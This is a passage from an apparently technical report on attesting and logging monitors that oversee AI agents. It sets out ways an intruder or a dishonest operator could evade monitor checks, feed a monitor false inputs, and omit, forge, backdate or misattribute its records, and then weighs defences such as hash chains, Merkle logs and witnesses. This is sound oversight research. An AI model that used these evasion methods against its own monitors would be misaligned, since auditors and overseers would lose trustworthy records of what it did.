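A quote describes the monitor as it was when a component measured it. An intruder can change the monitor after the measurement but before the monitor writes a record. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Mihalcea writes that frequent attestation can narrow the gap but that the gap "cannot be entirely eliminated".

More frequent quotes do not help if the monitor is measured only when it loads, because an intruder who controls the operating system can later rewrite the program in memory. A component outside the monitor has to measure the monitor's memory again.

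The following example is illustrative. A checker hashes the monitor's memory every 60 seconds, and the intruder cannot predict at which second. The intruder changes the program, keeps the change for 10 seconds and then restores the original. The checker notices only if one of its checks falls within those 10 seconds. For a change that lasts $d$ seconds and a check every $T$ seconds, with $d$ no greater than $T$,

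$$P(\text{escape}) = 1 - \frac{d}{T} = 1 - \frac{10}{60} = \frac{5}{6}.$$

The intruder therefore escapes five times out of six. Repeated changes are riskier, as the last column shows for ten changes at independent times.

| Length of each change | One change escapes | Ten changes all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 98% | 85% |
| 10 seconds | 83% | 16% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 0.1% |
| 60 seconds | 0% | 0% |

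The checker would have to run at least every 10 seconds to be certain of catching a 10-second change. The calculation also overstates the chance of detection because it treats each check as instantaneous. Hashing a large program takes time, during which an intruder could move the altered code into an area that the checker has already covered. The calculation also assumes that the schedule stays secret. An administrator might work out the schedule by watching the processor's load, and could then hide any change shorter than 60 seconds every time.

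In 10 seconds, an intruder can copy a signing key held in ordinary memory, restore the program and forge records for the rest of the month. If the key cannot leave a TPM, the intruder can get signatures from the chip only during those 10 seconds. At the half-second per signature that Parno reported, that is about 20 signatures, though one signature can cover many records.

Load measurements avoid this sampling problem. Suppose the company loads an altered rule file for 10 seconds and then reloads the approved one. If the operating system measures rule files as they load, the register keeps a trace of the altered file until a restart, and any quote taken before then reveals it. However, the register records only loading, so it does not change if an intruder exploits a fault to alter the program directly in memory.

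Load measurements also have practical problems. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments with Keylime, an open-source system that continuously checks servers using a TPM and Linux's own measurements of files. Unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms, and the experimenters found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection.

Checking the monitor just before important actions can narrow the gap. Mihalcea describes a case where an AI agent's service must present fresh evidence before it starts a payment or changes a configuration. The same draft notes that a relying party could ideally assess whether each change to a machine's configuration follows an agreed policy, but that, as far as the working group knows, current systems do not guarantee this.

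Attestation can also cover a particular run of a program along with its stored code. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) builds on a method called proof of execution, in which the verifier names a function and sends a random challenge. A root of trust on the device suspends all other software, runs the function and signs the function's code, its output and the challenge together. If anything interrupts the run, the device produces no proof. For a monitor, the output could be a record, and the signature would show which code produced it.

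Suspending everything else is impractical on a device that has other urgent work. Joia Neto and colleagues therefore allow interruptions but watch for interference with the function's code, its data and the order of its instructions. The code must stay unchanged from the start of the run until the measurement. Their prototype shows that the idea works on a single-core microcontroller, in a class of devices with only dozens of kilobytes of memory. It may not work for a server's monitor, which is far larger and may run on many cores at once.

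### What measuring from the bottom up achieves

The checker in the last example is also software, and an intruder who corrupts it can make it return the approved hash for an altered monitor. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) observe that attestation usually covers only a few parts of a system, and that an adversary could manipulate these shallow results to mislead the relying party. They argue that reliable attestation needs layers. In a layered design, a lower component measures the checker, and the checker measures the monitor.

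The order of these measurements matters. Suppose an intruder has corrupted both the monitor and a checker in the kernel, but not the hypervisor (the program beneath the kernel that hosts the virtual machine). If the checker measures the monitor first, it returns a false result. It can then restore its own original code before the hypervisor measures the checker two seconds later. Both measurements look correct, although the monitor is corrupted.

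If the order is reversed, the hypervisor measures the checker at 14:00:00, and the checker measures the monitor at 14:00:02. If the checker is already corrupt at 14:00:00, the hypervisor detects it. If the checker is sound then and stays sound, it detects the altered monitor two seconds later. To avoid detection, the intruder must corrupt the checker within those two seconds or have corrupted the hypervisor.

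Rowe proves a general version of this argument in *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement* (2016). If measurements run from the bottom up and still miss a corrupted component, the adversary must have either recently corrupted something the component directly depends on or corrupted something deeper in the system. *Principles of Layered Attestation* describes this as "recent or deep" corruption. It also shows how to preserve the guarantee as evidence passes through the system, under the optimistic assumption that each layer has a virtual TPM.

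The auditor cannot watch the measurements, so the evidence has to show their order as well as their values. The argument also depends on a sound checker recognising a corrupted monitor when it measures one. Corruption is easy to recognise in a program file with a known hash but hard to recognise in working memory, which changes constantly during normal operation.

The protection this result gives depends on the adversary. An outside intruder may find the hypervisor much harder to corrupt than the monitor. But "recent" can mean a very short time, and an automated attack might need only two seconds. The company installs the hypervisor and the firmware on its own server, so it can choose deep corruption. A confidential VM helps here because its lowest layers belong to the chip maker instead of the company.

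### Attacks that leave the code unchanged

An attacker may be able to take over a monitor without altering its code. The monitor reads text that the attacker may have written, such as a supplier's invoice. If the program has a bug in how it handles memory, a crafted invoice could overwrite the addresses that determine which instruction runs next. The attacker can then chain together short pieces of the program's own code to do something its developers never intended, a technique called return-oriented programming. Every instruction that runs is part of the approved program, so the program's hash remains correct.

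Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, proposed measuring the path that a program takes through its code. They divide the program into numbered blocks, each of which ends where execution can branch. Whenever execution leaves a block, a protected measurement engine updates a running hash,

$$H_i = H(H_{\text{prev}}, N_i),$$

where $N_i$ is the block's number. Before any of this, the verifier analyses the program, works out its legitimate paths and stores the hash for each. It then sends the device a nonce and compares the signed result with the stored hashes.

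The two-digit toy hash from the previous section illustrates this. Suppose block 11 of a monitor receives a tool call, block 22 checks it against the rules and block 33 writes the record. The normal path gives 0011 → 11, then 1122 → 55, then 5533 → 04. If an attacker makes the program jump from block 11 straight to block 33, the hash gives 1133 → 66 instead. The code is identical in both cases, but the path measurement shows that the check was skipped.

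Real programs have far too many paths to list one by one. A monitor that allows or blocks each of 20 tool calls has 2²⁰ possible paths, or about a million. Abera and colleagues reduce the number by measuring each loop as a separate small program and merging the result when the loop ends. They tested the method on syringe pump control software with about 13,000 instructions. They do not intend it for arbitrarily complex programs, and describe analyzing every path in a general program as an open problem.

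Path measurement also misses some attacks on data. If an attacker changes a stored value so that an unauthorised user counts as authorised, the program takes a legitimate path at the wrong time. The verifier can detect this only if it knows which path to expect. If an attacker redirects a pointer so that the program sends out a private key instead of harmless data, the path does not change, and Abera and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from their scope.

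This limit is serious for monitors because their verdicts depend heavily on data. If an intruder raises the alert threshold in memory, the program takes the legitimate path for calls that need no alert, and the verifier would have to repeat the monitor's judgement to see that this path was wrong. The problem is worse for a language model, which runs nearly the same instructions whatever its weights contain, so altered weights could change every verdict while barely affecting the path.

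### A sound monitor with false inputs

Even an unaltered monitor with no faults can produce misleading records, because it can record only the events that reach it. In March, the company could run the approved monitor on an attested server, with the record key safely inside, but connect it to a script that makes ordinary-looking tool calls while the real agent works over another connection. Every quote would be valid, but the month's records would contain only the script's calls and none of the real agent's.

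An enclave protects a single process, and its measurement does not cover the ordinary application outside it that calls its functions and receives the answers. Sasaki and colleagues explain that an attacker can start a genuine enclave from a tampered application, change the values that go in or come out, or call the functions in an unexpected order. The enclave still attests correctly. Suppose a monitor in an enclave counts failed payments and raises an alert after three in a row. The application could prevent the alert by inserting a fictitious success after every second failure.

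Sasaki and colleagues extend attestation to the application that calls the enclave. A separate program on the server, the attester daemon, measures the application's code when the operator deploys it and again when the application calls the enclave. The enclave proceeds only if the application and the software around it match the verifier's expected values. To stop an attacker from using measurements from a clean machine, the design uses a key that two enclaves can both derive only if they are on the same machine and are signed by the same developer. The researchers checked the protocol with a formal verification tool and built a prototype on Intel SGX.

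An enclave's main advantage is that the operating system does not have to be trustworthy. This protection weakens that advantage, because the design by Sasaki and colleagues adds the kernel, the firmware, the bootloader and the daemon to the trusted computing base. They assume that no attacker can modify the kernel after the machine starts, and they leave attacks through faults in these components out of scope. An auditor who suspects the operator would have to accept assumptions that the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary.

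Measuring more software also moves the boundary without removing it. The monitor's purpose is to observe an agent that nobody fully trusts, so at some point its information has to come from an unverified source. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, make this dependence explicit for agents that acquire new tools and memories as they work. They prove that such an agent cannot exceed limits that its user fixed in advance, provided that four premises hold:

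- every protected action passes through the monitor;
- the monitor never underestimates an action's effects;
- the agent cannot delegate more authority than it has;
- the agent cannot modify the monitor.

Attestation can support the premise that nobody has modified the monitor. It can also help to show that every action passes through it, if the measurements include the settings that route the agent's traffic. It does little for the premise about effects, which Zhang and Zhang write as

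$$\text{Eff}(S_t, a) \subseteq \text{Req}(a).$$

Here $\text{Eff}(S_t, a)$ is what action $a$ actually does when the agent and its tools are in state $S_t$, and $\text{Req}(a)$ is the request as the monitor interprets it. The two can differ because the monitor works from a simplified description of the system. Suppose a tool called "archive invoice" is updated and now also sends a copy of each invoice to an outside address. The agent makes the same call, and the monitor writes the same record, which describes the request accurately but omits the most important effect.

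The auditor's best protection against false inputs is a second source that the company does not control. If the agent pays suppliers through an outside bank, the bank has its own list of payments. Suppose the bank lists 412 payments in March and the monitor's records contain 397. Even if the attestation is valid, at least 15 payments reached the bank by another route or went unrecorded. This comparison works only for actions that leave a record outside the company's control. Reading a file on the company's own server usually doesn't, so the auditor has to rely more on the monitor's inputs for the 14:02 record than for a payment record.

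### An approved monitor can still be a poor one

Birkholz and colleagues write about checking that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'". For a monitor, "good" means only that its hash is on a list. Haldar and colleagues regard this as the most serious shortcoming of ordinary attestation, because the relying party wants to know how a program behaves but learns only exactly which program is running. Any conclusion about behaviour then depends on trusting whoever made claims about the program, usually its vendor.

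The company could exploit this without breaking any rule. It could propose a monitor with 300 rules, none of which concerns bank details, and ask the publisher to register its hash. It could also keep running an old version with a known fault, if the list of reference values still includes that version.

Keeping the list current is hard because, as Haldar and colleagues point out, users can often apply any subset of a program's patches in any order. Ten optional patches allow 1,024 subsets, and each may produce a different hash. Verifiers fall behind, and users may put off security fixes so that their software keeps passing. A strict attestation policy could therefore make a monitor less secure.

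A monitor can also be free of exploitable faults and still miss much of what it should catch. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares each AI agent's actions on a shared supercomputer with limits on its files, network connections and tools. In one test, these limits alone caught 75% of the attacks, and the monitor needed an optional list of known attack patterns to catch the rest. The hash of a version without that list would also verify if someone had approved that version.

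Li and colleagues use "behavioural attestation" to mean checking the agent's actions, not the monitor's integrity. They assume that the attacker cannot compromise the verifier's signing keys and that the defender controls the program that collects data on each machine. Remote attestation of the monitor could give an outsider evidence for some of these assumptions, but it would not improve the detection rate.

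Haldar and colleagues proposed *semantic remote attestation* to check a program's behaviour directly. The program runs inside a trusted virtual machine, meaning a language runtime such as Java's rather than a simulated computer. The runtime has access to the program's structure and controls its execution, so it can check properties that a remote party specifies. The remote party can also send its own checking code. An auditor could use this to check whether every call to the bank-details database leads to a record, whichever version of the monitor is running.

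Their prototype used a modified Java runtime to check a simplified file-sharing protocol. In such protocols, computers can announce false addresses or claim to have files they lack, and attackers can use these messages to flood a victim with traffic. The checking code confirmed that each announced address was the sender's own and that each advertised file existed. Sending 5,000 messages and receiving the replies took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks. These checks were very simple, so the result does not show that more demanding ones would add as little time.

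The method also allows graded answers. If a program satisfies four of five properties, the remote party can reduce its trust instead of refusing all contact. An update no longer makes attestation fail as long as the required properties still hold.

The runtime and its standard libraries still need ordinary attestation by hash, so the approach reduces the number of programs people must approve, but not to zero. The prototype did not use trusted hardware, which the researchers had no access to. They acknowledged that few existing analyses covered the properties a remote party would care about. Code that watches the monitor's behaviour is itself a monitor, with its own inputs and possible faults.

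A program can check a property as precise as "writes a record for every database call", but people want a language-model monitor to make judgements that are too imprecise to check this way, such as recognising when an agent is misusing supplier data. The auditor needs test results to assess those judgements. If an independent evaluator tests one build of the monitor against known cases and publishes the results with the build's hash, attestation can show that the company ran the same build. The auditor can then apply the evaluator's error rates to the March records, to the extent that the company's agent and its work resemble the test cases.

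## How a compromised monitor can fabricate records, and how far secure logs limit it

The error rates from such tests apply only while the tested build is running. If someone else takes control of the monitor, they choose what goes into the March records.

| Manipulation | Example in the invoice case | Who suffers | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit | No record of the agent reading the bank details | The auditor, and suppliers whose details leaked | The database's own log |
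| Alter | The record names an address list instead of the bank details | The same people | The database's copy of the request |
| Insert | A record of an approval or a call that never happened | The auditor, or the person or agent that the record blames | No matching entry in another system |
| Reorder or backdate | An approval given after a payment appears before it | The auditor, and anyone who objected in time | Times in other systems |
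| Attribute to the wrong agent | The payments agent's action appears under the invoice agent's name | The blamed agent's developer, or the employee who instructed it | The credentials that the tool received |
| Show different histories | The auditor and a regulator receive different logs for March | Both readers | Nowhere, until the readers compare their copies |

An omission is often the hardest kind of tampering to find, because the auditor has no suspicious record to examine. Inserting a false record is riskier for the forger, because the auditor can check it against other sources. For example, a recorded payment should have a matching entry at the bank.

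Some manipulations also shift blame. Suppose an administrator copies the bank details and makes the monitor record that the agent read them on a clerk's instructions. The clerk may lose her job, and the agent's developer may spend weeks looking for a nonexistent fault. If everyone treats the monitor's log as the neutral account, neither can easily contradict it.

A forger can make the monitor write a false record, or can change a true record later. Secure logging methods deal with later changes.

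### Hash chains

A hash chain links each record to all the earlier ones. When the monitor writes record $r_i$, it computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

and stores $h_i$ with the record. This is the TPM's register rule, applied to records instead of software. With the toy hash from the earlier examples, starting from 00, four records with the values 12, 35, 58 and 26 give the chain 12, 71, 77, 63. If someone deletes the second record, the remaining three give 12, 94, 17. An auditor who already holds the value 63 can see that the log has changed. With a real hash function, altering, inserting or reordering records would also change the final value.

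An auditor who has only the company's copy does not get this protection, because the company can recompute the chain after the deletion and hand over a consistent log that ends in 17. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that design genomes, reports this weakness in the system's log. One administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, and can rewrite the log from any point onwards. Removing records from the end is even easier. The first three records form a valid chain that ends in 77, and nothing in them shows that a fourth existed. The verifier therefore needs the latest chain value and the number of records from a source that the administrator does not control.

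A secret key makes the chain harder to recompute. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value that only someone with the key can compute from a message. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of a chain protected by MACs, using logs of ten records. Five kinds of tampering were tried 100 times each: changing a field, deleting a record, swapping two records, replacing a code with random characters, and splicing in a forged record. The check caught all 500 attempts, but it works only if the attacker doesn't have the key. A monitor needs the key to write its records, so whoever takes over the monitor can usually use the key to produce valid codes for any history.

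### Keys that change after every record

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to limit the damage from a stolen key. Their monitor would replace its key after every record and erase the old one:

$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i).$$

In the invoice case, the monitor and the testing firm would first share a secret starting key. For each record, the monitor extends the hash chain and computes a MAC of the new chain value with the current key. It then derives the next key and erases the current one. The firm can derive every key from the starting key, so it can later check the whole log.

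Suppose an intruder takes over after record 500. The intruder finds $k_{501}$ in memory but cannot run the hash function backwards to obtain $k_{500}$, so it cannot forge any of the first 500 records. It could delete records 498 to 500, but a replacement for record 498 would need a MAC made with $k_{498}$, which no longer exists on the server. The intruder could forge record 500 only if it arrived before the monitor erased $k_{500}$.

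The scheme also protects the beginning and end of the log. The monitor registers the log with the trusted party at the start, so nobody can later claim that the log never existed. A closing record, protected by the last key, shows that nobody has cut off the end. An intruder can still delete the whole file, but the trusted party will notice.

A dishonest operator can get around this protection more easily than an intruder can. The company could keep a copy of the starting key, or save the server's memory on 1 March and derive every later key from it. Attestation helps if the monitor creates its starting key inside a TEE and sends the firm an encrypted copy. The firm can then check that the approved program holds the key. That program erases old keys and does not give the company a copy.

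The testing firm must also keep the starting key secret, because anyone who has it can forge the entire log. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) criticise schemes with shared keys because the public cannot verify the logs and the schemes need continuous support from a trusted server. Public-key versions avoid the shared secret but require heavy computation from both the logger and the verifier.

### Merkle-tree logs

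To check one record against a later chain value, an auditor has to process every record in between. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) avoids this with a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains.

With the toy hash, the records 12 and 35 give 71, the records 58 and 26 give 06, and those two results give the root, 25. To prove that the third record, 58, is in the log, the company sends the auditor the values 26 and 71. The auditor hashes 5826 to get 06, then hashes 7106 to get 25, which matches the root. In a real tree, the company would send a hash of the neighbouring record, so the auditor would not have to see its contents.

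The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles. For a log of 2²⁰ (about a million) records, it contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a 3 KB proof, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, so it is probably fast enough for a monitor that records tool calls.

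This proof, called a membership proof, shows that a record is in one version of the log. An incremental proof shows that a later version still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose the auditor receives one root on 4 March and another on 1 April. If the company removed a record dated 2 March and rebuilt the log between those two dates, it cannot produce an incremental proof connecting the two roots.

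Someone has to request these proofs, because a log's keeper who knows that nobody will audit a root can tamper with the events it covers. Crosby and Wallach's design allows for a keeper that is dishonest from the start, whereas Schneier and Kelsey's scheme protects only what an honest machine wrote before it was compromised. But the programs that submit events can still submit false ones, and in the invoice case the monitor is one of those programs. A Merkle log can therefore expose a storage administrator who changes the monitor's records, but it will also preserve any false record that a compromised monitor submits.

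### Outside anchors and witnesses

Each of these methods needs someone outside the company to hold a key, a chain value or a root. Anchoring means sending the latest value at regular intervals to an outside party, such as the testing firm, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes blockchain anchoring for AI agents' records but also accepts other kinds of service. It notes that an append-only log in the operator's own domain does not by itself remove the need to trust the operator.

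Anchors also limit backdating. If the firm receives a chain value at 14:03, all the records that value covers existed by then. If the firm replies with a signed random number and the monitor adds it to the chain, every later link was created after the reply. With anchors every minute in both directions, a forger can misstate a record's entry time by only about a minute.

If the company keeps two logs and anchors them with different parties, neither party may notice. The auditor could then receive one root for March and a regulator another, each with valid proofs. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, called for readers to exchange roots but left the method for later. Syta and colleagues then proposed having independent witnesses jointly sign each root before readers accept it, and NovaFabric uses this approach for its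 records of agent sessions.

An honest witness signs a new root only if an incremental proof connects it to the last root the witness signed. If readers require signatures from $k$ of $n$ witnesses, any two groups of $k$ witnesses share at least $2k - n$ members. With three of five, the company could show two histories by corrupting one witness and keeping the others from comparing roots. It would need to corrupt three witnesses if readers required four of five.

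The IETF is standardising SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a general service for signed statements. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, designed it with software publishers in mind. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and any other conditions in its policy, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains a proof of inclusion that a reader can check offline. Everyone with access to the log must see the same sequence of statements. A monitor could act as an issuer, submitting only hashes if its records are confidential.

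In the SCITT architecture of Birkholz and colleagues, registration proves that an issuer made a statement, but not that the statement is true. An issuer can register some statements and withhold others, and the order of registration may differ from the order of signing. The auditor should reject a March record that has no receipt, but even if every record has a receipt, the monitor may not have recorded every call.

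The architecture became a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. In late November 2026, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the working group's document list, showed that the specification for the service's programming interface was with the RFC Editor. The IETF's steering group was due to discuss one receipt format on 17 December, and a second had just appeared as a working group draft. The list also included 39 related drafts by individuals, which the working group had not adopted. Many of these are about records of AI agents' actions.

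| Manipulation | Hash chain with a value held outside | Changing keys | Audited Merkle log | Anchors with witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, alter or reorder old records | Caught for records the value covers | Caught for records from before the compromise | Caught for records under an audited root | Caught for anchored records |
| Cut off the newest records | Caught only if the value covers them | Caught if the log must have a closing record | Caught only if an audited root covers them | Caught only if an anchor covers them |
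| Backdate a new record | Shows its position, not its time | Shows its position, not its time | Shows its position, not its time | Caught beyond about one interval, with anchors in both directions |
| Show different histories | Caught if readers compare values | Caught if readers compare logs | Caught if readers compare roots | Caught if enough witnesses are honest |
| Omit, invent or misattribute an act when writing | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

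No logging method can remove the limit in the last row. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that nothing can protect the entries a machine writes after an attacker takes control of it. Kelsey repeated the point in an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), writing that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Newer systems for AI agents have the same limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines hash chains, Merkle trees and blockchain anchors, but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach the recorder.

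### A compromise between two checks

Suppose the testing firm checks a monitor every five minutes. The 10:00 check passes, as all the earlier ones did. An intruder takes over the monitor at 10:02, and the 10:05 check fails. The monitor keeps an ordinary hash chain on its own server. In the version with anchoring, it also sends the latest chain value to the firm every minute, and the intruder takes over just before it sends the 10:02 value. The auditor knows the results of the checks but not the time of the takeover.

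| Time of the record | Who controlled the monitor | Without anchoring | With anchoring each minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10:00 | The approved program | Doubtful, because the intruder could have rewritten the file | Supported |
| 10:00 to 10:01 | The approved program | Doubtful | Doubtful, but supported if other sources date the takeover after 10:01 |
| 10:01 to 10:02 | The approved program | Doubtful | Doubtful, because the intruder could have replaced these records before the 10:02 anchor |
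| 10:02 to 10:05 | The intruder | Worthless, though the auditor knows only that they are doubtful | The same |
| After 10:05 | The intruder | Worthless without another source | The same |

Without anchoring, the failed check casts doubt even on records from 9:00, because the earlier checks showed which program was running but not which records were in the file. The monitor could prevent this by including its latest chain value in each quote, much as Sokolov included the hash of an agent's action. Each successful check would then also anchor the log.

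Changing the key after every record would stop the intruder from altering anything written before 10:02. But the auditor still could not tell where the genuine records end, since the intruder's records would also have valid codes. If the last genuine record was written at 9:58, the intruder could add a false one timestamped 9:59, and it would seem to come from before the successful 10:00 check.

Anchoring preserves the intruder's false records as well as the true ones, but it forces the intruder to settle on a version of events within a minute. If the intruder later learns that the bank has a record of a payment missing from the log, they can no longer add the payment without leaving a trace.

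The auditor could trust the records from 10:00 to 10:01 if other evidence, such as a suspicious connection in a network log, established when the takeover happened. The monitor's own log is unreliable evidence of that time. Schneier and Kelsey warn that an attacker might record a fake attack hours after the real one. If the intruder wrote a false alarm at 10:04 and the auditor took it for the moment of takeover, the auditor would accept two minutes of forged records.

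Logging methods alone do not show when the writer stopped being trustworthy, as Crosby and Wallach also note in their conference slides. With attestation, the takeover most likely happened between the last successful check and the first failed one, assuming that the checks can detect it and that no earlier intruder exploited the time-of-check gap. If the agent makes 20 tool calls a minute, checks every five minutes leave about 100 doubtful records, and hourly checks leave about 1,200. In the invoice case, a pass at 14:00 on 3 March and a failure at 15:00 would make the 14:02 record doubtful.

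If the monitor has a reliable, secure connection to a trusted machine, it can send each record there immediately, which protects earlier records from a later intruder. Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines without such a connection. A server that runs an AI agent usually has one, so the company would need a good reason to keep a month of records only on the server's disk.

### Comparing the log with an independent record

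To find out what happened during the doubtful period, the auditor needs a record from a system outside the intruder's control. Let $M$ be the set of calls in the monitor's log and $T$ the set in a tool's own log. If both logs should cover the same calls, those in $T$ but not $M$ are omissions, and those in $M$ but not $T$ are insertions. Calls that appear in both with different details point to an alteration.

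*Hearsay* (2026) applies this comparison to an agent's harness, the program that connects the model to its tools and writes the record. A process outside the harness's control logs every request to the model and every reply in a separate ledger. It links the entries in a hash chain and has a public service timestamp the latest one. One check looks for ledger entries missing from the harness's record, and a reverse check looks for text in the record that is missing from the ledger. A program has to make the comparison, because readers answered no better with the ledger. The program needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each record format, and exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds.

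Even a perfect ledger of this kind can confirm only that the model requested the bank details, not that the database returned them. If the model's reply includes a claim that it deleted its copy, the ledger shows only that the reply contained that claim.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented case with three logs: one from an agent, one from a server that issues permissions, and one from a mail gateway. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. For one email, the three logs agree, and they show that the server recorded an approval for the same recipient and attachment at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15. For another, the agent's log has only a confirmation from its chat window, and the server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, that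 email contradicts the firm's claim that it follows the policy. For a third, the server's log for that hour is missing, so Zhao leaves the question undecided.

The same firm controls all three logs in this example. Comparing them could expose an intruder who has taken over only the agent's log, but if an auditor suspects the firm itself, they would want at least one source outside it, like the bank's list of payments in the invoice case.

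A tool can also issue a signed receipt for each call, with the time, a hash of the request and a serial number. The auditor should get the receipts directly from the tool, because a compromised monitor could discard them. If only the monitor's copies survive, a gap in the serial numbers still shows that a receipt is missing, as when 871 and 872 are followed by 874. Network logs usually contain less, since the traffic is often encrypted, but they can show when the server contacted an unexpected address and how much data it sent.

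A second monitor can detect more than a network log if another organisation controls it and it observes the agent's actions independently. Its software should also differ from the first monitor's. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) give a hardware-testing example in which a coordinated attack got a half-wrong calculation past four identical witnesses at once. The same crafted invoice could similarly fool two copies of a monitor. Monitors on separate machines can also regularly write each other's chain values into their logs, as Schneier and Kelsey suggested, so that each log holds anchors for the others.

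An outside record can clear a falsely blamed agent only if it identifies which agent acted. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, and only 21.9% give agents their own identities. If two agents share a key, the bank's log shows that one of them made a payment but not which one, so it can't be used to prove that a monitor named the wrong agent.

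If each agent and each approving employee controls their own signing key, a compromised monitor can still write a false record about one of them, but it cannot forge their signature. This protection fails when the monitor also handles the agents' credentials, as supervisor programs commonly do. An intruder who takes over such a monitor can sign requests as whichever agent they want to blame.

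## Tests of software-only attestation of monitors

The checks described so far use a TPM or a TEE, but some machines have neither. Software-only attestation is meant to work without them. The verifier tells a program to compute a checksum of its own memory, reading it in an unpredictable order, and measures how long the program takes to respond. A checksum is a short value computed from data, like a hash but usually simpler and faster to compute.

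### Why the verifier times the answer

An early and influential example is SWATT, which Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues published in 2004 for small embedded devices. Mifsud describes its steps:

1. The verifier sends the device a random challenge.
2. The device feeds the challenge into a pseudorandom number generator, which turns one starting value into a long sequence of numbers. The same challenge always gives the same sequence.
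3. The sequence determines which memory location the device reads next, and each value it reads goes into the checksum.
4. The device returns the final checksum.
5. The verifier, which has a copy of the approved memory contents, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

Random reads hit some locations several times before they reach others. Probability theorists call the question of how many reads cover everything the coupon collector's problem. If the device has already read $i$ of $n$ locations, the next read finds a new one with probability $(n-i)/n$, so finding a new one takes $n/(n-i)$ reads on average. The sum over all locations is

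$$E(n) = n\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right) \approx n \ln n + 0.577\,n.$$

A device that reads memory locations at random needs an average of about 11 reads to cover all of 5 locations, and about 7,500 to cover 1,000. If a monitor uses a 16-gigabyte language model, divided into 16,000 blocks of one megabyte, the device would need about 164,000 block reads for each check, which is about ten times the size of the model.

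A correct checksum alone proves little, because neither the challenge nor the checksum function is secret. An intruder who has changed part of the monitor could keep the original elsewhere in memory and redirect the checksum's reads to it. Because the order of the reads is unpredictable, the intruder's code has to test before each one whether the location is among those it changed. Each test takes a little time, and after enough reads the verifier can measure the total delay. All of the security depends on this delay, so the altered monitor passes if the intruder can hide it.

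### Pioneer

*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) applied this idea to an ordinary computer with an Intel Pentium processor. The verifier sends a nonce and starts a clock. A small function on the computer turns off interrupts, the signals that let other software take over the processor, and computes a checksum of its own code. If the right checksum arrives in time, the verifier concludes that the function is unaltered and controls the processor. The function then hashes the program to be run, sends the hash and starts the program at once, so other software has almost no opportunity to interfere in between.

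Of the attacks the researchers identified, the one that adds the least overhead is to run an altered function that reads a clean copy of the original from another part of memory. To slow this attack, they made the checksum include the addresses that the function reads and jumps to. The altered function then has to correct an address on every pass through the checksum loop, which takes two extra instructions, or about 0.6 processor cycles.

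An intruder could save time elsewhere, for example by loading the code into the processor's cache in advance. The researchers put the largest possible saving at 0.2516 milliseconds, nearly all of it from a faster network connection. The attack has to cost more time than that, so the number of passes $n$ must satisfy

$$n > \frac{c \cdot a}{o} = \frac{2.8 \times 10^9 \times 0.0002516}{0.6} \approx 1.17 \text{ million},$$

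where $c$ is the processor's speed in cycles per second, $a$ is the time saved in seconds and $o$ is the extra cycles per pass. The researchers chose 1.25 million and doubled it to allow for variation in network delay. With 2.5 million passes, the attack adds about half a millisecond to a calculation of roughly 49 milliseconds.

The researchers tested this for two hours at each of two places on a local network, alternating between the correct function and one with the two extra instructions. The verifier rejected every answer from the altered function. At one place, it also rejected 5 of 60 answers from the correct function. The researchers said a better estimate of the network delay would avoid these errors.

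Such a small margin makes the method hard to use over the internet. If the delay between the company's server and the testing firm in the invoice case varied by 20 milliseconds, the function would need about 93 million passes by the same formula. On the 2005 hardware, that would take nearly two seconds, during which the server could do nothing else.

Even then, the server could forward the challenge to a faster machine and return that machine's answer. Seshadri and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the computer can communicate only with the verifier during the check. A network administrator who distrusts one computer can enforce this restriction by configuring the switches, but the testing firm can't because the company controls the network.

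The verifier must also know the exact processor model, clock speed and memory delay, and the processor must not run faster than its rated speed. The researchers could not prove that their checksum code was the fastest possible, and they found places in it where an extra instruction took no additional time. An attacker who found a faster version could use the time saved to hide the attack.

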